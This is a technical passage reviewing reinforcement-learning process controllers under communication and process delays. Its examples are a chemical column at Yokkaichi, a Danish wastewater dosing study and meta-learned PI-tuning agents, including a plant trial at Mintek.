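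The budget allows 10 milliseconds in each direction for the local network. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design* (Rácz and Reider, 2025) reports that some wired industrial protocols can tolerate gaps of typically up to about 10 milliseconds before they signal a fault. The one-minute control interval is an assumption.

| Step | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
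| DCS reads the sensor (every 10 s) | 5 | 10 |
| Data link passes the measurement on (every 1 s) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Policy reaches its next action (every 60 s) | 30 | 60 |
| Policy computes the action | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Data link passes the command back (every 1 s) | 0.5 | 1 |
| DCS writes the command (every 10 s) | 5 | 10 |
| Local network, both directions | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | about 41 | about 82 |

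Nearly three quarters of the 41-second average delay comes from the control interval, and most of the rest comes from the DCS. Replacing the local network with a mobile link that has a half-second round trip would raise the average by about 1%. For the column with a five-minute dead time, the 41-second delay lowers the largest stable gain by about 11%. Acting every ten seconds instead of every minute would reduce that loss to about 5%. The control interval therefore affects this loop far more than the choice of network.

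The tank rig had no slow DCS scan, and at an interval of 0.2 seconds the policy's waiting time averaged only 0.1 seconds. So the network and computing probably made up most of the delay outside the tanks.

The averages don't show jitter. The DCS, the data link and the policy each run on their own clock, so the age of the measurement that the policy uses changes from one action to the next, from almost zero up to 11 seconds. A dedicated hardware controller avoids much of this by reading, computing and writing in one fixed cycle. According to Rácz and Reider of the network supplier Ericsson, most low-level control still runs on such purpose-built machines, connected by wire. They warn that a cloud server adds irregularities of its own, for example when it moves a running program from one machine to another. Their size depends on the server and its other work, so a plant has to measure them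 on its own equipment by recording the time of every reading and every command.

### When an update arrives late or not at all

Rácz and Reider treat late and missing commands alike, as gaps during which the control loop is open. The equipment keeps running without feedback, so disturbances go uncorrected until commands resume. Many industrial systems stop everything after a communication fault, which is safe but halts production.

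Rácz and Reider looked for a better way to handle gaps in communication when controlling a robot arm from a nearby cloud server over a private 5G network. They assume that gaps are rare, that the longest possible gap is known, and that the controller recovers from one before the next begins. With software that accounts for the gaps, the arm followed its planned path about ten times more accurately during them. The robot's path is known in advance, but the next rain shower to disturb a column is not, so the simplest choice for a column is to hold the valves where they are.

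That is often good enough for a slow process. At Yokkaichi, the operators left the valves alone for about 15 minutes at a time, so a gap of a minute or two would not have been unusual.

A frozen measurement can do more harm than a missing command. If the data link fails but keeps delivering the last value, the policy keeps acting on that value. Suppose the reading is stuck at 28% with a target of 30%, and the policy moves the valve in steps, like the one on the 2020 tank rig. If it adds one point every two seconds, the valve is 30 points too far open after a minute, whatever the real level is. A policy that outputs a valve position would repeat the same position.

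OPC attaches a time and a quality flag to each value, so the program that runs the policy can reject old readings. The DCS can also use a watchdog, a timer that hands the valves back to the operators or to a PID controller when no new command has come for a set time. In the budget above, that time has to be longer than the one-minute control interval plus the ordinary waits, or the watchdog will trip in normal operation. It also has to be shorter than the time the process takes to drift out of its limits. The policy at Yokkaichi keeps the level within 5% either side of its target. If the level drifted by half a percent a minute, an assumed figure, a centred level would stay in that band for ten minutes, so a watchdog of two or three minutes would act well before the level left it. In a flow loop that settles in seconds, the same watchdog would act too late.

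At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits restrict what the policy can do, the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the policy off. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Yokogawa and JSR also planned how to respond if the policy malfunctioned, but they don't describe what happens to the valves when updates stop.

### Would an incident become public?

The accounts of the tank test and the ENEOS column describe no learned controller that oscillated because of a mismatch in scan rate or latency. The four years at Yokkaichi are reasonable evidence that this column's timing suits this policy, but weak evidence about other plants, because the process is slow and the reports of success come from the supplier and its customer.

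There are also few installations to learn from. When Yokogawa surveyed the field in February 2022, it found no other AI that directly changed valve outputs in a chemical plant. Even if ten such plants had run without trouble, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at the 95% confidence level.

Oscillation might also go unreported. During the 35-day test, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who saw the level start to swing would probably stop the policy and return to manual control. Accident reports mostly concern injuries, fires and releases, so a level that swings for an hour and wastes some steam would probably not appear in one. The plant might also blame the valve or the policy's training, because identifying latency as the cause requires a record of when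 each reading and command arrived.

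## Phosphorus removal at a Danish wastewater plant: training with no, constant and random delay

Yokogawa's published accounts do not compare policies trained with different delays. Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024) did so for a plant in Kolding, Denmark, in *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment with Time Delays*. They trained one policy with no added delay, one with a constant delay and one with a delay that changed at random from step to step. In simulation, the random-delay policy kept phosphorus closest to its target and had the lowest cost. This is limited evidence for delay randomization because the three policies differed in more than their delays, and the published figures appear to cover a single simulated day.

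### The plant and its simulator

Phosphorus in treated wastewater feeds algae in rivers and lakes, and Denmark taxes every kilogram that a plant releases. The Kolding plant removes part of the phosphorus with microorganisms and part with metal salts, which bind phosphate into solids that settle out. The policy sets the pump flows for two salts. An iron salt (JSF) enters between the first settling tank and the biological tanks, and polyaluminium chloride (PAX) enters between the biological tanks and the final settling tank.

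*Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control* (Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same plant, describes the existing controller. Every two minutes, the controller reads the phosphate concentration and sets the dose in proportion to the gap between that reading and the setpoint. The later study calls it a PID controller. Only one of the four biological tanks has a phosphate sensor, and the iron salt has to flow into that tank before it can affect the reading. PAX enters downstream of the sensor, so it can presumably change the reading only through sludge pumped back from the final settling tank. The two chemicals should therefore affect the reading with quite different delays.

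The researchers could not train on the plant itself, so they built a simulator from two years of its data. The simulator is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, that predicts the phosphate concentration two minutes ahead from the current conditions and the two doses. Each prediction is then used as an input to the next. Variables that the doses do not control come from the historical record.

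The policy's inputs are the phosphate concentration, the other measured variables and the time of day, week and year. They don't include the network's internal memory, which affects the results.

Errors in such a simulator accumulate because each prediction is an input to the next. In their earlier paper, Mohammadi and colleagues tried six kinds of network on the Kolding data. All predicted a single step with more than 97% accuracy but performed poorly as simulators over longer periods. The policies were trained on a refined version of the LSTM.

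In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026), an LSTM fitted to data from this plant had about twice the error of newer models when predicting ammonium. This is another reason for caution about the Kolding simulator, but it is weak evidence of the size of the simulator's error, because the test used a different LSTM, much smaller than its competitors, and did not cover phosphate.

### The learning algorithm and the reward

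Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor and critics on stored past steps, like DDPG in Siraskar's valve study, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates, like TD3 in the laser study. The DDPG and TD3 actors output a single action, while SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over doses. SAC also adds a bonus for keeping that distribution wide, so the policy keeps trying different doses during training.

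The reward at each step is

r = −C·(1 + P)

where C is the cost of the two chemicals plus the phosphorus tax. P is a penalty that grows exponentially as phosphate rises above its target. The researchers assumed prices of 0.20 kroner a litre for the iron salt and 3.54 for PAX, and a tax of 183.64 kroner per kilogram of phosphorus.

The penalty multiplies the whole cost, including the cost of the chemicals, so every litre counts double when phosphate is high enough that P equals 1. This doubling applies to the litre the policy adds now, even if phosphate is high because doses were too small half an hour earlier.

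Training ran for about 10 million steps, or 38 years of plant time at two minutes a step. The record covers two years, so training repeated the same weather and inflows about 19 times. Sixteen copies of the simulator ran in parallel. Some went through the record in order and others started at random points, with episodes of fixed or random length.

### How the wrapper adds delay

A wrapper is a layer of code between the policy and the simulator. Mohammadi and colleagues adapted theirs from *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020). It handles an observation delay ω, the age of the reading that the policy receives, and an action delay κ, the age of the doses that the plant applies. In the random case, each control step works as follows:

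1. The wrapper passes the policy a reading that is ω steps old.
2. The policy chooses the two doses.
3. The simulator applies the doses that the policy chose κ steps ago and predicts the next phosphate value.
4. The wrapper draws new values of κ and ω, each from its own range, with every whole number in the range equally likely.
5. It adds the latest doses to a buffer of past doses, and attaches the buffer, κ and ω to the next reading.

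The policy received an augmented state that included the two delay values. In the published pseudocode, the buffer length is the sum of the longest action delay and the longest observation delay. The constant-delay policy received the same kind of input, but with κ and ω fixed at their maximum values. The no-delay policy received only the current reading.

Mohammadi and colleagues give the ranges only as symbols, so readers can't tell whether the longest delay was four minutes or two hours, or compare it with the delays at a real plant.

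Drawing the delays independently at every step can also put readings out of order. If ω ranges from zero to four steps, the policy may get a fresh reading now and one from eight minutes ago at the next step. On 24% of steps, its new reading would be older than the one it already had. A real control system can keep the newer value, so the age of its data grows by at most one step at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* includes this limit, but the independent draws at Kolding do not. Independent delays could also make the pumps return to an old dosing command and then jump forward again.

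This is jitter, whereas the delay randomization described earlier draws one delay for a whole training run. Most of the delay at a wastewater plant probably comes from water moving through tanks and changes over hours with the inflow, so one draw per episode would imitate it better.

The policy also receives information that a plant may not be able to supply. A time stamp shows how old a reading is, but no instrument measures how long the iron salt will take to reach the sensor, and that time would be the larger part of the delay in a slow process.

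### Results for one simulated day

The researchers compared the best policy of each kind with the plant's existing controller. The costs in the table are in Danish kroner.

| Controller | Average phosphate (mg/L) | Deviation from target | Iron salt | PAX | Tax | Total cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID record | 0.98 | 24.17% | 149 | 354 | 2,421 | 2,925 | −7,275 |
| SAC, no delay | 0.85 | 19.17% | 657 | 2,193 | 2,127 | 4,977 | −6,941 |
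| SAC, constant delay | 0.69 | 9.81% | 887 | 1,204 | 1,781 | 3,871 | −4,971 |
| SAC, random delay | 0.62 | 5.59% | 807 | 267 | 1,579 | 2,653 | −3,294 |

The random-delay policy cut the deviation from the target by 77% and the total cost by 9% compared with the PID record. The policy trained without delay had the highest total cost, 70% above the PID record, and its deviation was almost as large as the PID record's. The paper does not define how it calculates the deviation.

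Mohammadi and colleagues write that the learned policies used fewer chemicals, but their figures contradict this. The random-delay policy spent 1,074 kroner on chemicals, compared with 503 in the PID record. It saved money overall because the tax fell by 843 kroner, more than the 570 kroner rise in chemical spending. At the assumed prices, it used about 4,000 litres of iron salt in the day, more than five times the 750 litres in the record. If the plant rarely doses that much, the simulator had little data from which to predict the effect.

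The constant-delay policy cost 1,219 kroner more in total than the random-delay policy. Of that, 937 kroner was for extra PAX, which costs nearly 18 times as much per litre as the iron salt. Timing could explain the difference if the two chemicals act with different delays, but chance during training could also lead a policy to use more of one chemical.

### Problems with the comparison

The researchers had no access to the running PID controller, so its figures come from replaying its logged doses in the simulator. The controller had chosen those doses in response to the phosphate measured at the plant. When the simulated phosphate drifted away from the measured values, the logged doses stayed the same, while the three policies could adjust theirs. The replay therefore understates how well the PID controller would perform in the same simulation. Its 24.17% deviation also includes any simulator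 error. Comparing the simulated phosphate with the plant's measurements under the same doses would show how large that error is, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The earlier paper describes the control law as a simple proportional rule, so a working feedback controller would not have been hard to simulate. For a fair comparison, its gain would need tuning in the simulator, where the policies were trained.

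The researchers also don't say which delays applied when they tested the policies, but the run lengths offer a clue. Dividing each total reward by the average reward per step, which the paper also lists, gives 720 steps, exactly one day, for the PID record and the no-delay policy. For the two delayed policies it gives about 734. The extra 14 steps might be the wrapper filling its buffer before the start. If so, the delayed policies ran inside the wrapper and the no-delay policy outside it, so each was tested only with the kind of delay it had trained on.

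The two delayed policies also faced delays of different average length. The constant delay was the maximum of the random delay's range, so if that range starts at zero, the random delay averages half as long. Longer delays worsen the best result that any policy can reach, so the constant-delay policy had the harder task. In the small numerical example from the first section, a controller that accounts for its pending actions and corrects the whole deviation at once accumulates a squared error of 1.81 with a delay of one step and 2.47, or 36% more, with a delay of two.

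The no-delay policy's poor result is more surprising. Its readings were current and its doses took effect without added delay, so it should have had the easiest task of the three, yet it earned the lowest reward even in training. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the policy's inability to account for the plant's inherent delays. They are probably right, but then the simulator must already include those delays, having learned them from the plant's data. An Aalborg University master's thesis, *Predicting Phosphorus Concentrations in WWTPs Using Data-Driven Methods* (2021), lists long time delays among the reasons wastewater processes are hard to model.

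If the simulator does contain the plant's delay, "no delay" means no added delay. The no-delay policy would then dose when phosphate is high, receive an unchanged reading two minutes later, and dose again, because its input doesn't include the salt already on its way. Such repeated dosing would make chemical spending high, and the policy spent 2,850 kroner on chemicals. The other two policies had the buffer of past doses, so their advantage over the no-delay policy may come from the buffer and not from training with delay. The experiment cannot separate the two, because no policy had the buffer without the added delay.

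The gap between the policies could also come from ordinary variation between training runs. Mohammadi and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the gap opened only near the end of training, so stopping earlier or starting from another random seed might have changed the ranking. They also don't say whether they kept the test day, 15 September 2022, out of the training data. Several of the researchers work for Krüger, whose system controls the plant, but the team did not try the policies at the plant.

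The study gives fairly good support for including a policy's recent actions in its input when the process responds slowly. The evidence that random delays are better than constant ones is weak. There is almost no evidence on whether training with random delays protects a policy from a plant with different timing, because the study reports no test at a delay outside the training range.

### Matching rewards to the actions that earned them

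Delay also makes it harder for the algorithm to work out which dose caused a good result. This is known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem. At Kolding, the reward reflects the cost of a dose at once, but the tax and penalty fall only after the phosphate does, and by then the policy has chosen many more doses.

SAC passes credit backwards through its critics. For each stored step, it trains them towards the target

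r + γ·[Q(s′, a′) − α·log π(a′|s′)]

where r is the reward of that step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. Q is the lower of the two critics' estimates, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. The term with α is the bonus for a wide distribution. A dose that will help later can raise this target only through the value of s′. If s′ contains just the current phosphate reading, it looks the same whether or not the policy has dosed, and the critics see a cost without a benefit. With the buffer, s′ includes the new dose, so the critics can learn that phosphate will fall. The credit then moves back one step at a time over many updates.

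Mohammadi and colleagues say that their method assigns credit only once the effects of the latest action have shown up in the state, but their pseudocode has no such mechanism. It stores each action with the reward from the same step and relies on the critics to account for delayed effects.

Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Reinforcement-learning-based control of convectively-unstable flows*, did move the rewards. They studied the thin layer of fluid along a flat plate, where small disturbances grow as they travel downstream. A policy trained with DDPG pushes on the fluid at one point to cancel the disturbances. The reward depends on the disturbance remaining further downstream, so an action cannot affect it until the fluid has carried the action's effect there.

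They measured this delay in the simulation before training. Starting from undisturbed flow, they applied random noise and random actions and noted when the reward first moved away from zero. This took 120 time units in the two-dimensional flow and 25 in a simpler one-dimensional model. During training they kept states and actions in separate buffers and stored the reward from time t together with the state, action and next state from time t − 120.

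Without control, the energy of the downstream disturbance was 0.08886. A policy trained on unshifted rewards reduced it by 87.74%, to 0.01089. A policy trained on realigned rewards reduced it by 99.49%, to 0.00045, which is about 24 times lower than with unshifted rewards.

This works when the delay is constant and known. Xu and Zhang warn that the delay may be impossible to obtain in real applications. At a treatment plant, for example, the inflow never stops varying, so there is no undisturbed state from which to time the first effect of a dose. The Kolding reward would also be difficult to shift. Only the tax and penalty should move, because they reflect earlier doses, while the chemical cost belongs to the present one. But the penalty multiplies the chemical cost, so the two parts cannot be separated without redesigning the reward.

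When the delay is unknown and variable, the algorithm has to estimate it. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026) describes this for a policy that divides bandwidth and computing capacity among mobile network users. An LSTM predicts the delay of each reward, and the training uses that prediction.

Another approach is to train the critic without the delay. The critic is used only in training, so it can use information that the policy will not have at the plant. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the delay comes from the time the network's layers take to compute, the critic learns from ordinary stored steps and only the actor's update reproduces the delay. The Kolding simulator could support something similar, since during training it has the current phosphate value even when the policy receives an old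 one.

### A comparison that could settle the question

Veolia and Aalborg University have published the plant's record as *Wastewater Treatment Plant Data for Nutrient Removal System*, which has the data other groups would need to repeat the experiment or run a better test.

The most important addition is a policy that has the buffer of past doses but no added delay. If it matched the delayed policies, the benefit at Kolding would come from the buffer. The constant delay should equal the average of the random delay, so that the two training tasks are similarly difficult. Another policy should train with one random delay per episode, which is closer to how delays at a plant vary. The no-delay policy without a buffer would remain the baseline.

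Each kind of policy would need perhaps ten training runs with different random seeds, and the results should include all of them. Every policy would then run at the same series of fixed delays, from zero to about twice the longest delay in training, and also with jitter. A plot of reward against delay would show how quickly each policy gets worse as the test delay moves away from the training delay. The test days must not appear in the training data, and there should be enough of them to include dry weather and storms. A PID controller that reacts to the simulated phosphate would take the place of the replay.

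All of this would still depend on one simulator. Running the trained policies on a second simulator of a different type, fitted to the same data, would show whether they had learned to exploit errors in the first. For instance, if the random-delay policy's 4,000 litres of iron salt did not remove enough phosphorus in the second simulator, its low cost would be an artefact of the first.

After that, the policy could run at the plant in an advisory role, as at Yokkaichi, with operators deciding whether to follow each recommendation. The two-minute control interval leaves them little time to do this at every step, so they would have to review the doses in blocks of perhaps half an hour. That would change the timing again, and the policy would need to have been trained with the new timing.

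## Agents that tune PI controllers, trained over a range of dead times

The Kolding policies set the doses themselves, so every delay between plant and policy became part of the control loop. Several research groups instead use the neural network as a tuning agent. An ordinary PI controller in the DCS moves the valve, and the network occasionally adjusts that controller's settings. Communication latency then delays only these adjustments. If one arrives a minute late, the controller uses slightly outdated settings for that minute, and if the connection fails, the PI loop still works.

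A PI controller has two settings, the gain Kc and the integral time τI. Its output is

u = Kc·(e + (1/τI)·∫e dt)

where e is the error. A higher Kc or a shorter τI corrects errors faster but brings a loop with dead time closer to oscillation, so the right values depend on the process gain K, the time constant τ and the dead time θ. Engineers often find these three numbers with a test on each loop. McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, instead trained a single agent on a whole range of processes, so that it could tune a new one without retraining.

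### Training on random processes

For each training run, the simulator drew K and τ uniformly between 0.25 and 1 and the ratio θ/τ uniformly between 0 and 1. The dead time then stayed fixed for the whole run, unlike at Kolding, where the delays changed at every step. The setpoint jumped between 1 and −1 every 11 time units, and the agent adjusted the PI settings every 2.75 units. Every run began with Kc = 0.05 and τI = 1, which give a very slow response on any process in the range, so good control by the end of a run had to come from the agent's adjustments. Training took about 750,000 runs of 40 adjustments each.

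The agent receives the current settings, the error and the integral of the error, but not K, τ or θ, so it uses a recurrent network to infer the process dynamics from the response.

Once the loop has settled, the error is zero and the controller's output, (Kc/τI)·∫e dt, must equal the setpoint divided by K. The network's memory can therefore extract K from the integral, whatever the dead time is. It can extract information about τ and θ only from readings taken while the process is still moving.

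The agent minimizes the squared difference between the measured response and a target response. The target stays constant during the dead time and then approaches the setpoint with a time constant of 2τ, so the agent is not penalized for a delay that no controller could avoid. A penalty on changes to the settings encourages the agent to settle on constant values.

The critic also received the true K, τ and θ during training, which reduced the largest mean squared error on a setpoint step from 0.467 to 0.030. K, τ and θ are not needed at the plant, because only the actor runs there.

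### Results inside the range

After the agent's settings had converged, McClement and colleagues tested it across the range with a setpoint step from −1 to 1. They compared its settings with those from SIMC, a tuning rule that calculates them from known values of K, τ and θ.

| Process | Mean squared error | Kc, agent | Kc, SIMC | τI, agent | τI, SIMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case: K = 0.5, τ = 1, θ = 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.876 | 0.909 | 1.042 | 1.067 |
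| Worst case: K = 0.25, τ = 0.25, θ = 0.1 | 0.0300 | 1.227 | 1.667 | 0.367 | 0.283 |

The worst case has a moderate dead time, so dead time probably did not make it hard. A process with a small gain and a short time constant needs the largest change from the starting settings, and the penalty on changes keeps the agent from reaching the ideal controller gain.

These results are weaker evidence about dead time than they appear. The SIMC gains in the table equal τ/(K·(2τ + θ)). As θ rises from zero to τ, this ideal gain falls only from 0.5/K to 0.33/K, whereas the range of K alone changes it fourfold. The target response is also slow, so by the usual calculation a PI controller with the SIMC settings for θ = τ stays stable until the dead time reaches about 6.4τ. An agent could therefore misjudge the dead time badly within this range and still control the process tolerably.

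The PI settings came within 10% of their final values after a single setpoint change on fast processes with a large gain. Slow processes with a small gain took 13 changes, or about 140 time units, although control was already reasonable after the first. More frequent setpoint changes would speed this up, because the agent can learn almost nothing from a loop at rest.

The agent also adapted to changes in the process during operation. When the time constant drifted from 0.4 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 with the agent running and 0.0673 with its earlier settings frozen. This is about an 11-fold improvement, although McClement and colleagues call it 100-fold. When K doubled, the agent's error was about a ninth of the error with frozen settings. They report no run in which only the dead time changed.

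### Why seconds drop out

The training range deliberately has no units. Measuring time in multiples of a constant c, so that t = c·t′, does not change the form of the first-order-plus-dead-time model, but replaces τ with τ/c and θ with θ/c. The PI controller also keeps its form, with the same Kc and with τI/c in place of τI. A process with a time constant of 60 seconds and a dead time of 15 seconds therefore has the same tuning problem as one with 60 minutes and 15 minutes. The best gain is the same for both, and the best integral time is the same number, in seconds for the first process and minutes for the second.

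The ratio of dead time to time constant, θ/τ, and the number of agent samples per time constant still matter after time is rescaled. An agent trained on time constants between 0.25 and 1 can tune a process with a time constant of an hour if it adjusts the controller correspondingly less often. Rescaling time doesn't change θ/τ, so the training range has to cover every ratio that the agent will meet.

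The argument holds only if every time in the loop scales together, but some delays in a control system are fixed. A DCS that scans once a second adds the same delay to a fast loop as to a slow one. The flow loop from the latency budget has a time constant of five seconds and a dead time of one second, so its θ/τ is 0.2. If a remote policy moved the valve with five seconds of latency, θ/τ would rise to 1.2, outside the training range. If the PI loop runs in the DCS, the ratio stays close to 0.2.

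McClement and colleagues tested the scaling on a simulated tank whose level a PI controller regulates through a pump. The tank process is nonlinear and much slower than the training processes. An accurate linear approximation of it has a gain of 1.7, a time constant of 55 seconds and a dead time of 13 seconds. To imitate a plant where engineers know the process only roughly, they set up the agent using a cruder model with a gain of 1.2, a time constant of 30 seconds and no dead time.

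They subtracted the average level, divided the data by 10 and rescaled the controller's output so that the rough gain became 0.5, near the middle of the agent's training range. They also treated 60 seconds as one unit of training time, which made the rough time constant 0.5 as well. On this scale, the real process had a gain of 0.71, a time constant of 0.92 and a dead time of about 0.22, all inside the training range. The settings nearly converged in about four minutes, and 1 cm of noise in the level readings, which was absent from training, made little difference.

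Centring the rough estimates in this way allows them to be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. Whether engineers can estimate that accurately depends on the plant. The simulation imitates a physical rig in a Honeywell laboratory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) reports a fitted time constant of 301 seconds and a dead time of 9.2 seconds for that rig. If an agent had been set up with the 30-second estimate, the rig's time constant would have been five times the longest in its training.

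McClement and colleagues did not run their agent on the rig. Lawrence and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a PID controller there, but they trained from scratch on that one process, without first training over a range of dead times. Their learning program only supplied new PID parameters to a standard industrial controller, which exchanged signals with the equipment. If tracking became too poor, the system switched back to parameters known to be stable.

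Tuning on the rig took 30 to 50 minutes and gave an average absolute error about 18% below that of SIMC. The pretrained agent took four minutes on the simulated tank, about a tenth as long. The difference is far smaller in time constants, with roughly 4 for the tank and 6 to 10 for the rig, and the two tests used different criteria for when tuning was finished.

### Why the agent acts less often than the controller

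The PI controller has to act often to avoid adding delay to the loop. The agent needs a longer interval between actions because the effect of new settings shows only over the whole response to a setpoint change or disturbance.

Frequent adjustments also make the memory's task harder. With one reading a second and a time constant of an hour, one time constant spans 3,600 readings, and recurrent networks struggle to connect events that far apart. But if the agent acts too rarely, the response is over before its next reading, and the agent misses the information about τ and θ. The 2.75-unit interval was already long for the fastest training processes, whose target response has a time constant of 0.5 and is more than 99% complete when the next reading arrives.

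One sampling interval has to suit every process in the training range, which limits how wide the range of time constants can be. The range is also limited because good values of Kc and Kc/τI can differ by orders of magnitude between processes, and neural networks train poorly on inputs and outputs of such different sizes. Rescaling a new process into a narrow range avoids both problems.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for PID Controller Tuning*, Liu, Badgwell and Kovalski had the agent act much less often than the PID controller it tuned. The agent let the controller run for 200 samples, received all 200 readings and then changed each setting by at most 50%. On a simulated process with a dead time of 10 and two lags of 5, it controlled well but kept changing the settings instead of settling. Liu and colleagues note that this effectively made it a nonlinear controller. The more often an agent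 changes the settings, the more its own delay matters and the less it gains from leaving the fast loop to the PI controller.

### Adding a second lag and derivative action

Many processes have more than one substantial lag. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems*, McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) extended the agent to processes with two time constants, τ1 and τ2, and to PID controllers, which have one more setting than PI controllers. They sampled K and the larger time constant, τ1, from 0.25 to 1, and the ratios τ2/τ1 and θ/τ1 from 0 to 1.

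The agent again followed the target closely across most of the range and did worst when both K and τ1 were small. In one run, τ2 rose from 0.1 to 0.8 while the dead time was only 0.05, and the agent adjusted the settings. An extra lag acts partly like dead time, so this run is the closest either study comes to testing a delay that grows during operation.

The extension also offers better evidence that the memory contains the dead time. In the first-order study, McClement and colleagues reduced the 100 numbers in the network's memory to two dimensions and found processes arranged in a grid by K and τ. Because they had fixed the ratio of dead time to time constant, the grid could not show whether the memory separates the two. In the second-order study, they fixed K and τ1 instead, and the memory still varied systematically with τ2 and θ. This evidence is a pattern in a plot, and they did not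 report how accurately the dead time could be recovered. Both studies took place entirely in simulation.

### What a wide range of delays costs

When the range of dead times is wide, a controller with fixed settings has to stay stable at the longest one. The cost is easiest to see for a PI controller whose integral time equals τ. The controller then cancels the lag of the process, and the loop simplifies to

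dy/dt = r·e(t − θ), with r = K·Kc/τ

This loop is stable as long as r·θ is below π/2, or about 1.57. A common choice is SIMC's recommended default, r = 1/(2θ), which gives a quick response and keeps the loop stable until the dead time grows by a factor of π.

Suppose the dead time can be anywhere from 1 to 10 seconds. The table shows how long the loop takes to complete 63% of a setpoint change, including the dead time.

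| Actual dead time | Settings matched to the actual dead time | Fixed settings matched to 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.3 s | 20 s |
| 3 s | 6.9 s | 20 s |
| 10 s | 23 s | 23 s |

At a dead time of one second, the fixed controller is almost nine times slower than it needs to be. Settings tuned for one second would respond quickly at that dead time but become unstable above 3.1 seconds. Training a fixed gain on randomly drawn delays produces a compromise between the two. In the small numerical example, the gain that performed best on average was well below the best gain without delay.

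Over the range that McClement and colleagues chose, with the slow target response, the compromise would reduce performance little, because the SIMC gain for θ = τ is only a third lower than the gain for no dead time. Their agent benefits more from identifying K and τ than from identifying the dead time. Memory becomes valuable for handling dead time when the range of dead times spans a factor of ten or when the loop has to respond about as fast as its dead time allows.

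The earlier paper *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Approach to Process Control* (McClement, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) shows how a policy can fail when it cannot tell processes apart. Its policies adjusted the process input directly, and its processes had no dead time. A policy that received no past actions failed on two processes with gains of 1 and −1 because it could not tell which way its actions pushed the process. A policy with a second network that compressed past data into a short description of the process controlled both well.

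In the next test, on 15 first-order processes, McClement and colleagues also gave the plain policy its last four actions, which in principle was enough to identify the process. The policy still reacted almost identically to processes with time constants of 1 and 2, and controlled the slower one less well. One version of the descriptive network distinguished the two processes, but another, which produced a probability distribution over descriptions, did not. Memory therefore makes adaptation possible but doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn to adapt.

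Adaptation also brings a risk that fixed settings avoid. In the example, settings matched to a dead time of 10 seconds keep the loop stable up to 31 seconds, but an agent that tunes for a dead time of one second keeps it stable only up to 3.1 seconds. If the dead time then jumps to five seconds, the loop oscillates until the agent has collected new data and changed the settings. Delays that vary from one step to the next change far too fast for such an agent to follow.

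### A plant test at Mintek

Mintek, a minerals research organisation in Johannesburg, moved a tuning agent from simulation to a working platinum concentrator. In *Learning to Tune a Class of Controllers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent trained on simulated first-order processes with gains from 1 to 15, time constants from 0.5 to 10 seconds and dead times from 1 to 10 seconds. The ratio θ/τ therefore ran from 0.1 to 20, whereas McClement and colleagues limited it to 1. The simulation also included noise, rounded signals, disturbances and, in about half the runs, a nonlinear actuator.

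This agent has no recurrent memory. It sets new values of Kc and τI every ten minutes, based on the last hour of readings, taken once a second. A program first fits these readings with a small linear model that predicts the measurement from its last two values and the last 20 seconds of controller output. This fit identifies the process, and the agent receives the model's coefficients. In 600 simulated tests, the agent scored better than a standard tuning formula that had the exact K, τ and dead time of each process.

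That result required a change to the reward. An early version of the agent raised the gain and shortened the integral time during quiet periods until the loop oscillated, with the controller output swinging between about 0 and 80%. It corrected the tuning at its next adjustment. The reward was close to zero for any error above about 3.7 units, so small and catastrophic oscillations received about the same reward. After a penalty proportional to the error was added and the setpoint was smoothed, only three of 100 test runs had oscillations lasting five minutes or more.

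At the concentrator, the agent tuned the controllers of two water flows in the grinding circuit. Its effect differed between them.

| Loop | Gain and time constant from earlier modelling | Change in integral absolute error | Change in standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water into the mill | 1.1 and 4.1 s | −8.3% | −16.1% |
| Water into the sump below the mill | 6.1 and 8.1 s | +36% | +74% |

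The baseline is the settings that engineers had chosen by hand. Even on the better loop, the average error doubled, so the improvement was small. On the sump loop, the agent chose gains that were too aggressive, and the flow oscillated around the setpoint. Increasing the span of past output in the fitted model from 10 to 20 seconds did not help, nor did smoothing the flow measurement, and Mintek abandoned the test.

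The suspected cause of the oscillation was that the sump loop's dead time exceeded the longest in training. Earlier modelling had found the delay on both loops negligible, which counts against this explanation. The previous section's arithmetic also counts against it. If the agent had treated the loop as having the full 10 seconds of dead time, a suitable Kc would have been about 0.07, and the loop would have stayed stable up to a dead time of 31 seconds. A dead time slightly beyond the training range could therefore have caused the oscillation only if the agent mistook it for a much shorter one.

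The same mistake inside the range would be just as harmful. For a dead time of one second, Kc would be about 0.66, which is unstable on this loop once the true dead time exceeds 3.1 seconds. The agent could have made such a mistake because a quiet loop gives the fitting program little information. The agent tended to recover after an oscillation, when the data showed the process moving, which fits this explanation. Valve friction, which the training simulation did not include, is another possible cause.

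The results do not include a test in which the valve was stepped by hand and the flow's response timed, which would have tested the dead-time explanation directly. The sump loop therefore does not show how an agent behaves beyond its trained range, though it does show that ten minutes is a long time to wait for a correction on a flow loop. After an interruption, the agent needed an hour of new data before its next decision, so Mintek had the controllers return to conservative settings in the meantime. The system also restored known safe settings if the errors grew too large.

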